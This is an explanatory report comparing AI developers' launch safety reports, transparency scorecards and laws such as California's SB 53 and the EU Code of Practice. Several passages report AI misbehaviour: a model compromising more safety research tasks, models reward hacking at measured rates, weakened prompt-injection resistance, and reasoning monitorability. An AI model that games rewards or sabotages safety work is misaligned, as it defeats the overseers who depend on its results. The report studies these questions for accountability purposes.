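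Mistral did sign in Seoul. Free Systems lists two of its reports from 2026, on Mistral Medium 3.5 and a model called Le Chaton Fat.

### Reports at launch and reports on a schedule

Anthropic's Risk Reports, such as those of February and August 2026, are not tied to launches. The company added them to its Responsible Scaling Policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. In the same version, it dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

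Under the old rules, finding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors carried on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave the resulting pressure as a reason for the change. In remarks quoted by Gallagher, he recalled "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe Anthropic gave in to it. But any developer is under the same pressure when it tests a finished model it badly wants to sell and publishes the results the day the model goes on sale.

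A report that comes out every few months, whether or not there is a launch, removes some of that pressure. It can also describe the company's monitoring and internal use of AI, which don't change with each model. Employees may find it easier to be frank about a danger when nothing has to happen as a result, but even a frank report does less to protect the public if the company is free to carry on.

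Scheduled reports also go out of date quickly. The August Risk Report had a cut-off date of 15 July. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it described as its most capable model yet, on 1 September (48 days after the cut-off) and Fable 5.2 on 9 November (117 days after). If the Risk Report had been the only document available, customers would have had no safety results for Fable 5.1 when they started using it.

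OpenAI takes a third approach with its Safety Evaluations Hub, whose figures it can update at any time. This suits measures that change as a developer adjusts a model, such as how often the model invents facts. But figures alone can't show why a developer decided to release a model, so the hub can't replace a system card.

The two kinds of report work best together. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of another 200-page card, treats the August Risk Report as essential background and focuses on what changed. Anthropic could write its cards the same way. The Risk Report would contain the long arguments about the company's safeguards and internal use, and each card would give the new model's results, compare the model with the last one, and list any arguments in the Risk Report that no longer hold.

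## How published reports score against checklists

A 300-page system card can still leave out what a reader needs, so several research groups have scored developers' documents against fixed criteria. Their percentages and letter grades are hard to compare because the groups measured very different things. One graded how well developers described individual biology tests, while another graded whole companies, including their work for the military.

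### Three reports against STREAM

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues checked the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, the standard for describing chemical and biological tests. They graded every test in a report separately, because a developer may describe one test well and another badly. For most tests, two of the three authors judged each criterion independently, and all three then met to settle disagreements. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams for comment.

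At least one report met 16 of the 23 applicable criteria, eight of them fully. But the description of any one test usually met far fewer. OpenAI's description of a test on correcting laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 criteria at least partly, and its description of a set of long-form questions on biological risk met 8 of 22. Anthropic's best test description met 11 of 23, and Google's best met 5 of 19.

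This table shows some of the criteria. The first two rows concern a virology test that all three companies used in some form.

| What STREAM asks for | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | No | No | Yes |
| Human experts' scores | Yes | Yes | No |
| An example question, from any test | No | No | No |
| A full account of elicitation | No | No | No |
| The evidence that would have changed the company's conclusion | No | No | No |

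The gaps in the first two rows would be easy to fix, since each company left out something that a rival had published. Some missing details, such as the number of questions, were already in the paper that introduced the test, so the developer only had to copy them.

The last three rows are harder. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the sensitive words removed and having an independent body vouch for the elicitation. They also suggest that developers announce in advance what combination of results would suggest a much higher risk, though developers could revise that view later. Anthropic had published a threshold for each test, but not how results from several tests could together change the verdict. OpenAI has since filled part of this gap. For most tests, its GPT-6 Astra card gives the score that would have caused concern.

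The comparison has some weaknesses. All three authors helped write STREAM, and only one of them made the initial assessment of Google's report. The three reports also came out before STREAM did, so the low scores don't show that anyone ignored it.

Reed and colleagues did not mark developers down for publishing late. They graded Google on the Gemini card of 27 June 2025, which came out 94 days after the public got access to the model. The first card, from April, contained no chemical or biological results to grade.

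### Sixteen signatories against the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored companies rather than reports. They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, not press reports or leaks, showed it had done what the indicator described. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model.

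OpenAI scored highest with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, and the mean was 53%. The evidence ends on 31 December 2024, before every launch discussed in the previous section, so these scores don't measure how the companies report now.

Seven of the indicators come from commitment six, the promise to publish reports. The average on these was 64%.

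| Company | Score on public reporting | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | Nothing |
| Amazon, Google | 86% | Adversarial testing |
| IBM, Nvidia | 86% | Safety evaluations |
| OpenAI | 71% | Limitations, appropriate uses |
| Meta | 71% | Societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Microsoft | 71% | Safety evaluations, societal risks |
| Cohere | 71% | Safety evaluations, adversarial testing |
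| Salesforce, Stability AI | 57% | Safety evaluations, societal risks, adversarial testing |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI | 43% | Safety evaluations, societal risks and two others |
| Apple | 14% | Everything except capabilities |

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only seven reported on societal risks, and only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) reported safety evaluations.

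Because every indicator carries the same weight, IBM and Nvidia scored higher than OpenAI without reporting any safety evaluations. They earned points for describing limitations and suitable uses, which OpenAI did not do. A reader who wants to know whether a model is dangerous would rank OpenAI higher.

Timing did not affect the scores either. None of the seven indicators includes a deadline, and Wang and colleagues accepted documents published at any time up to the end of 2024. A report released six months after a launch could therefore earn as many points as one released the same day.

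Small differences between companies' scores mean little. The two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 judgements, mostly because the commitments are vague, and OpenAI leads Anthropic overall by only one indicator. For most of the commitments, a company that scored zero may also have kept its promise without publishing proof. This doesn't apply to commitment six, which is a promise to publish.

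### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score AI companies on 100 indicators of transparency. The indicators cover how a company built its flagship model (including the data and computing power it used), the model's capabilities and risks, and how people use it. Those on capabilities and risks are the closest to the safety part of a launch report.

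The latest edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. The mean score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from the previous edition but 4 points higher than in 2023. IBM came first. The models scored include o3, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), so the index doesn't cover the 2026 reports.

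Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents a 17-point drop in the average score as a fall in openness across the industry, but the drop probably exaggerates that fall. The researchers added new indicators and made several old ones harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points while publishing as much as before. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, which changed the set of companies being averaged. Scores for the same companies on the unchanged indicators would be better evidence of a decline.

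A company's willingness to cooperate may also affect its score. Seven companies, including IBM, Google, Meta and OpenAI, submitted their own transparency reports, but the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic, xAI and four others. One of the researchers, Kevin Klyman, who had also worked on the White House scores, took a job at Google in October 2025, which created a possible conflict of interest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) states that the team had finalised all scores before then and that a colleague reviewed his contributions.

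### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, publishes letter grades for AI companies twice a year, partly to pressure them through their reputations. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey.

Two of the areas bear most directly on launch reports. Risk assessment has six indicators and information sharing has ten. These are the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026):

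| Company | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | B- | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | B- | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | D | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D | D- | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | D |
| Mistral | F | D- | F | Not graded |

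The top three companies scored higher on sharing information than on nearly everything else. They scored lowest on existential safety, which covers companies' plans for keeping control of much more capable systems. None of the nine companies got above a D+ in that category.

OpenAI's overall grade fell even though the reviewers ranked it first for risk assessment, praising its wide range of tests and its use of outside testers. A company's overall grade can therefore fall even when its launch reports improve. The reviewers also criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause development, which Axios made its main story about the index.

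The reviewers' complaints about xAI do concern what a launch report should contain. They found "gaping holes" in its evaluations, which included no results on AI research skills. They also found no procedure linking a crossed threshold to the decision to deploy. xAI does publish some dangerous-capability scores, but a reader can't tell what the company would do if a score were bad.

The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the reports on Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. Each reviewer could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute publishes only the average grade, so readers can't tell whether a C means that seven experts agreed or that some gave an A and others an F.

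### A close reading of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

A team led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety, part of the Norwegian research institute Simula, closely read Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The team compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models. By the time Simula published its summary, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with a US export control order.

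The team's main finding is that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing tools or large computing budgets, and others on settings that paying customers can't use. Simula notes that the same is true across the industry.

Its second complaint is about emphasis. Besides the sevenfold increase in compromised safety research tasks, Mythos 5 got worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic's launch post described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Both accounts could be accurate, because Anthropic was summarising a broad automated assessment and the sevenfold increase comes from one specialised test. The increase is also hard to judge without the starting rate, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% is a much smaller problem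 than one from 10% to 70%. But a customer who read only the launch post would not have known that anything had got worse. Simula found similar regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

The most specific criticism concerns Anthropic's decision to make the model perform worse on some advanced tasks, as a safeguard, without telling the user. Anyone testing the public model on those tasks might have mistaken the result for the limit of its ability.

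Simula also credits Anthropic with saying more than OpenAI or Google about how its model compared with rivals and about contamination, the leaking of test questions into the training data. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing some of the details about contamination that earlier cards contained.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have replied publicly to the analysis, but it had already changed the hidden safeguard. On 11 June, two days after publishing the card, Anthropic revised its description of the measure. According to its change log, requests that trigger the safeguard now go to an Opus model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model either refuses a request about building highly capable AI or passes it to a weaker model, and that users get a notice in both cases. The notices resolve the objection about secrecy, although the models' first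 users didn't receive them.

A close reading can reveal misleading emphasis that a yes-or-no indicator misses. But another team might reach different conclusions from the same card, and a close reading produces no score to compare with next year's.

### Why the rankings disagree

The same company can rank near the top in one exercise and much lower in another. A dash in this table means that the researchers did not score the company.

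| Exercise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reed and colleagues, most criteria met for a test | At least 11 of 20 | 11 of 23 | 5 of 19 | — | — |
| Wang and colleagues, all commitments | 83% | 80% | 77% | 67% | 53% |
| Wang and colleagues, public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 86% |
| Future of Life Institute, overall | C | C+ | C | D+ | — |

Google beat OpenAI on public reporting in Wang and colleagues' exercise but did much worse against STREAM. This is mostly because Wang and colleagues checked whether a company had covered a subject at all, while Reed and colleagues checked how much detail it gave. Google tends to list limitations and intended uses in a short card, which earns points for coverage but very few for detail. The two exercises also assessed documents from different years.

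IBM came seventh in Wang and colleagues' overall ranking and first in the Transparency Index a year later. This is partly because the index gives credit for openness about how a company built its model. Developers of the most capable models often keep this secret, even in very long reports. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Anthropic did not disclose the size, architecture, training data or training methods of Mythos 5. A company can be open about its training data without having tested for dangerous capabilities, and vice versa.

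Of these scores, STREAM is the best for deciding whether to believe a developer's conclusion about biological weapons. The Safety Index is more useful for judging a company's general conduct. None of the scores shows whether a report was published by launch day, so readers have to check the dates separately.

### Disclosure is not safety

A transparency score, like a STREAM grade, measures what a developer disclosed, not how safe its model is. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that even the Safety Index, which covers more than transparency, doesn't certify how safely any particular model performs.

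Direct tests of models give different results from checklists. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker that runs 17 benchmarks on models acting as agents. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives a rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind had received the same grade for information sharing five months earlier. Two Gemini 4 models did best on prompt injection, with attackers succeeding about 2% of the time.

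The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Flash is a small, cheap model and Astra is a flagship. Gray Swan has also tested models for OpenAI, although it says it pays for its public evaluations itself. But the large differences between models, and even between benchmarks for the same company, are a good reason not to use a disclosure grade as a safety rating.

Some of the scoring rules also reward companies that have done very little. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, several of them because they make no models that generate either. They also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company was doing something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child safety groups, although its encrypted messaging prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

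### How to satisfy a checklist and tell readers little

A developer that knows the criteria can write a sentence addressing each one. Suppose one criterion is that the developer states what result would have changed its conclusion. The developer could answer that it would have reconsidered if the model had designed a new pathogen without any human help. That is a condition, but one so extreme that no plausible test result would have met it. A scorer would have to judge whether the condition is reasonable, and honest scorers will disagree more when a checklist requires more judgement.

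Companies can also use the same word for different measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026) examines whether developers report how well people can supervise a model by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind now publish results on this, including how much the reasoning helps a monitor. But the paper points out that Anthropic defines and measures these concepts in its own way, so readers can't compare its figures with another company's. Two of the paper's authors assigned the scores and then consulted outside researchers, which is a weaker check than having several people score independently.

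Missing test settings cause a similar problem. *Evaluation Cards* collects 213 published results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations. For 202 of them, the temperature (which controls how much the model's answers vary), the maximum answer length, or both are missing. Reported scores on one mathematics test, MATH-500, range from 84.7% to 98.9% depending on who tested the model. Each organisation has published a score, but nobody else has enough information to work out why the scores differ.

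GPT-5's system card is the clearest example of a report that meets a checklist without giving outsiders enough information to verify its results. *Silent Updates* (2026) credits the forty-page card with four items on its checklist, including detailed safety scores for several variants. OpenAI identifies those variants only by general names such as "gpt-5-thinking", but gives software developers dated versions of the model, such as the one from 7 August 2025. Because the card doesn't match the scores to a date, outsiders can't be sure they are rerunning a test on the same version. OpenAI could have prevented this by printing the version's date next to the scores.

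## What the law now requires at launch

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a summary of their safety assessment for each new frontier model by the time they deploy it. The companies' 2023 pledge set no such deadline. Under the European Union's Code of Practice, developers write a much fuller report, but most of it goes only to a regulator. New York and Illinois have also passed laws. New York's takes effect in 2027, and the audits in Illinois start in 2028.

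### Which developers California's law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. California was the first state to pass a law specifically about the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The legislators thought voluntary reporting wasn't enough. They wrote that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient".

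*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived in full by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the training into stages. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, so a small lab owned by a company with revenue above that amount also counts as large.

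This test is simpler than the one in the White House pledge because nobody has to decide whether a model is "overall more powerful" than its rivals. A developer over the threshold has to report even if a competitor has already released a better model. But outsiders usually can't check whether a model is over the threshold, because developers often keep their computing totals secret. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and must consider, among other things, whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a model is covered.

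Computing power is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks that require another law.

### What the developer has to publish

Section 22757.12(c) requires a "transparency report" either "before, or concurrently with," deployment of a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer has to include:

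- its website and a way for people to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A company could put all of this in an ordinary launch post. The safety material comes from an extra duty on large developers, which have to add summaries of:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that they carried out under their safety framework
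- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved
- the other steps they took to follow the framework for this model

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that escapes the control of its developer or user. This narrow definition excludes a model that unfairly rejects a million job applicants, and it seems to exclude a cyberattack in which a human criminal closely directs the model.

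A developer can put the required information in a system card or model card instead of writing a separate document. The cards that OpenAI and Anthropic publish are long enough to include it easily. But the minimum is low. The Act requires only "summaries", so a developer doesn't have to give test scores, explain its elicitation or say what result would have changed its mind. The Act encourages developers to match the best practice in the industry but doesn't require it. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have fallen short if the Act had applied to it, because the card contained no results from dangerous-capability evaluations.

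The Act largely lets developers decide whether a minor update needs a new report. A large developer's framework must describe how the company determines when it has modified a model enough to need one, so readers can look up the rule in advance. The definition of a frontier model counts only the computing power used in training, and the Act doesn't say whether a company "substantially modifies" a model by letting it think for longer. A developer could therefore argue, as Google did about Deep Think, that an old report covers a new mode of the same model.

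### Whether a free experimental release counts

Section 22757.11 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. The definition doesn't mention payment or general availability. The only exception is for giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

The invented company Larkfield let anyone use Wren Experimental for free from 1 March. If Larkfield is a large developer and Wren is over the computing threshold, the report was due that day, because members of the public are third parties and Larkfield gave them the model to use. Larkfield published the report on 31 March, so it was therefore 30 days late. Its declaration on 15 June that the model was generally available doesn't affect the deadline.

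Larkfield could answer that it released Wren to collect feedback and improve the model, much as Google explained its own experimental releases, so the primary purpose was development and the exception would apply. This argument would be good for a closed trial or for early access given to METR, but it is weak for a free worldwide release. Most users of such a release want help with their own work, and Larkfield wants them as customers. Software companies also collect feedback on finished products, so if feedback were enough, hardly any release would be a deployment. The Act also requires a liberal interpretation that serves its purposes, one of which is to give the public "timely and accurate information".

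This is only a reading of the text, and a court might give more weight to the developer's stated purpose, especially if a trial was short or had a limited number of users.

The 2023 pledge covered only public releases, but California's definition of deployment also covers some private ones. Under SB 53, giving a single outside customer access to a model counts as deployment unless the main purpose is to develop or test the model.

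A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public doesn't see them.

### Redactions, misleading statements and fines

A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the full version for five years. California's law is more lenient on trade secrets than the 2023 White House pledge, whose sixth commitment had no exception for them, but the pledge did not commit companies to explaining what they left out.

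The Act also forbids any frontier developer to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. These bans aren't limited to transparency reports, so a claim in a launch post or an interview could break them. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. An honest executive who repeated a safety claim without checking it might meet only the good-faith condition. The exception covers only statements, so it doesn't excuse a late report.

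A large developer that breaks these rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can bring the case. For a company with revenue just above $500 million, the maximum per violation is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a far smaller share. The Act doesn't specify whether each day of delay is a separate violation, which could greatly affect the penalty for a report that is six weeks late. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing would face no fine under this clause.

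The same penalty applies if a large developer fails to follow its own safety framework. This may be the most important part of the Act for model reports, because if a company promises in its framework to publish test results or its reasons for deploying a model, the Attorney General can now enforce that promise. The company can still change the framework, but it has to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Companies may respond by promising less in their frameworks.

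### Putting California's law into practice

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law contains "no systematic way to verify compliance". The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It was arguing against SB 53 as a national model, but its description fits the law's text. A developer has to disclose how far outsiders were involved in its assessments, but it can comply without involving any.

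A developer may not retaliate against an employee who works on critical safety risks and reports a violation to the Attorney General, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the violation occurred. This whistleblower protection matters for launch reports because the people who saw the original results are the most likely to know if a published summary is false.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment, is more favourable to the law. It argues that regulating AI too early may lock in bad policy, while waiting too long may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check their claims.

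The checking is less developed. A year after the law passed, Ziosi and her co-authors still treated basic questions as open for the state to decide, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a safety framework should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They also concluded that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". The detail in a framework directly affects the launch report, because a developer only has to summarise the assessments that its framework calls for. A developer with a vague framework can therefore publish a vague report and still comply with the law.

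The authors know the subject from close up, but that closeness is also a drawback. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which has to apply the law they were assessing, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to obey it. A member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI, which also has to obey it.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The most relevant one for launch reports is that the state should set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Random Length News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

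The panel also suggested that state officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a California Senate hearing the previous month that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. Other proposals would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees and cut the time for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. These are only recommendations, and legislators could not propose bills based on them until 7 December.

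### The European model report

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For models already on the market, SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* gives 2027 as the start of enforcement.

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to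 update it.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the benefit as a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume a company following the Code is following the law. However, the Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". The two descriptions are compatible if regulators assume compliance at first but can drop that assumption when they find evidence against it.

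Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and other companies had signed the Code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but can show this in another way.

A company that follows the safety chapter writes a "Model Report" for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The required contents are far more detailed than California's:

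- **The model:** its design, training and capabilities, the versions on offer, the principles it should follow and its standing instructions
- **The decision:** a detailed justification for accepting the risks, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and how the company decided to go ahead
- **The tests:** all relevant results, with the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines, plus at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
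- **The safeguards:** what they are, their limitations, and how the risks compare with and without them
- **Outsiders:** any available reports by independent evaluators, or a justification for not using any
- **The future:** how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

STREAM asks developers to publish much of this. Stating the conditions under which the justification would fail is similar to another criterion, stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. None of the three reports graded by Reed and colleagues met that criterion. The random samples go further than most published reports because an official can read the answers and judge whether the scores make sense.

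The report is due by the time the company puts the model on the European market. Labelling a model "experimental" doesn't postpone the deadline, because under the AI Act a company can make a model available on the market without charging for it. The Code permits a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain anything that materially changes the wider risk landscape and the justification for accepting the risks, which the company therefore has to work out before launch.

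The Code is clearer than SB 53 about updates. A company must revise its report if a change materially undermines its earlier justification. Examples include more training, new tools and more computing power when the model answers. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the revision before offering the changed model. It must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

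### How much of the European report the public sees

The AI Office gets the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. Signatories promise the public only a summary, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary must still include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

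The Code also sets no deadline for the public summary. A company could give the AI Office 300 pages on launch day and publish two pages a month later without breaking the Code. If the company is a large developer under SB 53, it would still have to publish its Californian summary on launch day. The AI Office can also ask the company for more than it submitted.

The long account is useful only if officials have time to read it. The experts who led the drafting praised the AI Office's staff but wrote that there were few of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

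### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it didn't apply to any launches in 2025 or 2026. From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to have an independent compliance audit every year, according to *United States*, an article by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. California's law has no such requirement. An auditor could compare a published summary with the company's own records, which readers can't do. But an annual audit comes too late to correct a misleading report before people start using the model.

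All three states' laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls required transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The similarity makes it easier for a company to write one report for several states. However, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's approach, found disagreement over key definitions and what the rules should cover.

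Congress could replace the state laws with a federal one, which lawyers call pre-emption, but it had not done so by late November 2026. Tam describes several proposals with support from both parties, including independent audits and evaluations before deployment, but none had become law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to set up a Justice Department task force that would challenge state AI laws in court. The order doesn't cancel any state law by itself, and SB 53 remains in force.

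The elections of November 2026 made a simple federal ban on state rules less likely. Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, and most bills need 60 votes to pass. Republicans would therefore need at least 16 Democrats to join them to pass a ban. Trump could veto a strong federal safety law, and Congress would need 67 senators and 290 members of the House to override him. A compromise might combine some federal duties with limits on state laws. Its value to readers of model reports would depend on whether it kept California's launch-day deadline.

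SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. California can let companies meet their duty to report incidents by following an equivalent federal rule, but the Act has no such arrangement for transparency reports.

### The laws and the 2023 pledge compared

In this table, a dash means that the document has no rule on the subject.

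| | White House pledge, July 2023 | California's SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Companies that signed | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with most safety duties only above $500 million in revenue | Signatories whose models have systemic risk |
| Releases covered | Public releases of models more powerful than the industry frontier | New or substantially modified frontier models that third parties can use | Models on the EU market |
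| Deadline | — | Before or at deployment | For the AI Office, market launch, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report. For the public, — |
| Dangerous capabilities | Published evaluations | Published summary of assessments and results | Full results for the AI Office, high-level description for the public |
| Limitations in performance | Published | — | Description of capabilities and tendencies for the AI Office |
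| Bias and fairness | Published discussion | — | Only if the company identifies a systemic risk |
| Red teaming | Published results | Only as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Relevant results for the AI Office |
| Role of outside evaluators | — | Published summary | Their reports, or reasons for using none |
| Enforcement | — | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | The Commission enforces the AI Act |

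SB 53 is stronger on timing and enforcement than the commitments companies made in 2023, and it covers more kinds of release. But the companies promised reports with a wider range of contents. For example, SB 53 does not require a developer to disclose whether a model treats women and men equally or where it tends to make mistakes.

### Has the pledge lapsed?

The companies intended their 2023 commitments to last until "regulations covering substantially the same issues" came into force. A company that wanted to end its commitments could now argue that SB 53 meets this condition. The companies didn't specify federal regulations, and people outside California can also read a report published online. The word "substantially" also allows for some gaps in what the regulations cover. The law is firmer than the pledge on the central issue of whether a developer must publish safety results for a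 new model.

The companies made a national promise to the federal government, and it is reasonable to object that one state's law should not end it. If federal law later overrode SB 53, the public would have lost both the promise and the law that was supposed to replace it. The objection is not decisive, though, because the largest developers have to obey SB 53 now, whatever Congress does later.

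The contents are a bigger problem for the company's argument, because SB 53 doesn't cover "substantially the same issues" as the 2023 promises. One of the four items that the companies agreed to report on includes bias and fairness, which SB 53 doesn't cover. Nor does it require companies to describe a model's limitations. The 2023 promises also covered subjects other than model reports, such as labelling AI-generated images, on which SB 53 has no rules.

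The argument still fails when the EU's rules are included, because commitment six was a promise to inform the public, and a confidential report to the AI Office doesn't do that. The rules do strengthen the argument on bias, since companies that follow the Code have to consider discrimination when they list a model's possible risks.

The pledge is therefore still in effect. Even if it lapses one subject at a time, and SB 53 has replaced at least the part about catastrophic risk, a company gains very little. SB 53 now requires large developers to summarize that part for their frontier models by launch day, and the pledge's promises about bias and limitations remain.

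## Disputes over whether launch reports met California's law

Because SB 53 makes a large developer follow its own safety framework, an outsider can build a case against a company by comparing two documents the company wrote. The Midas Project has done this for four of OpenAI's 2026 releases. The documents prove part of each accusation, but proving the rest would require records that only OpenAI holds.

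### GPT-5.3-Codex and the safeguards against misalignment

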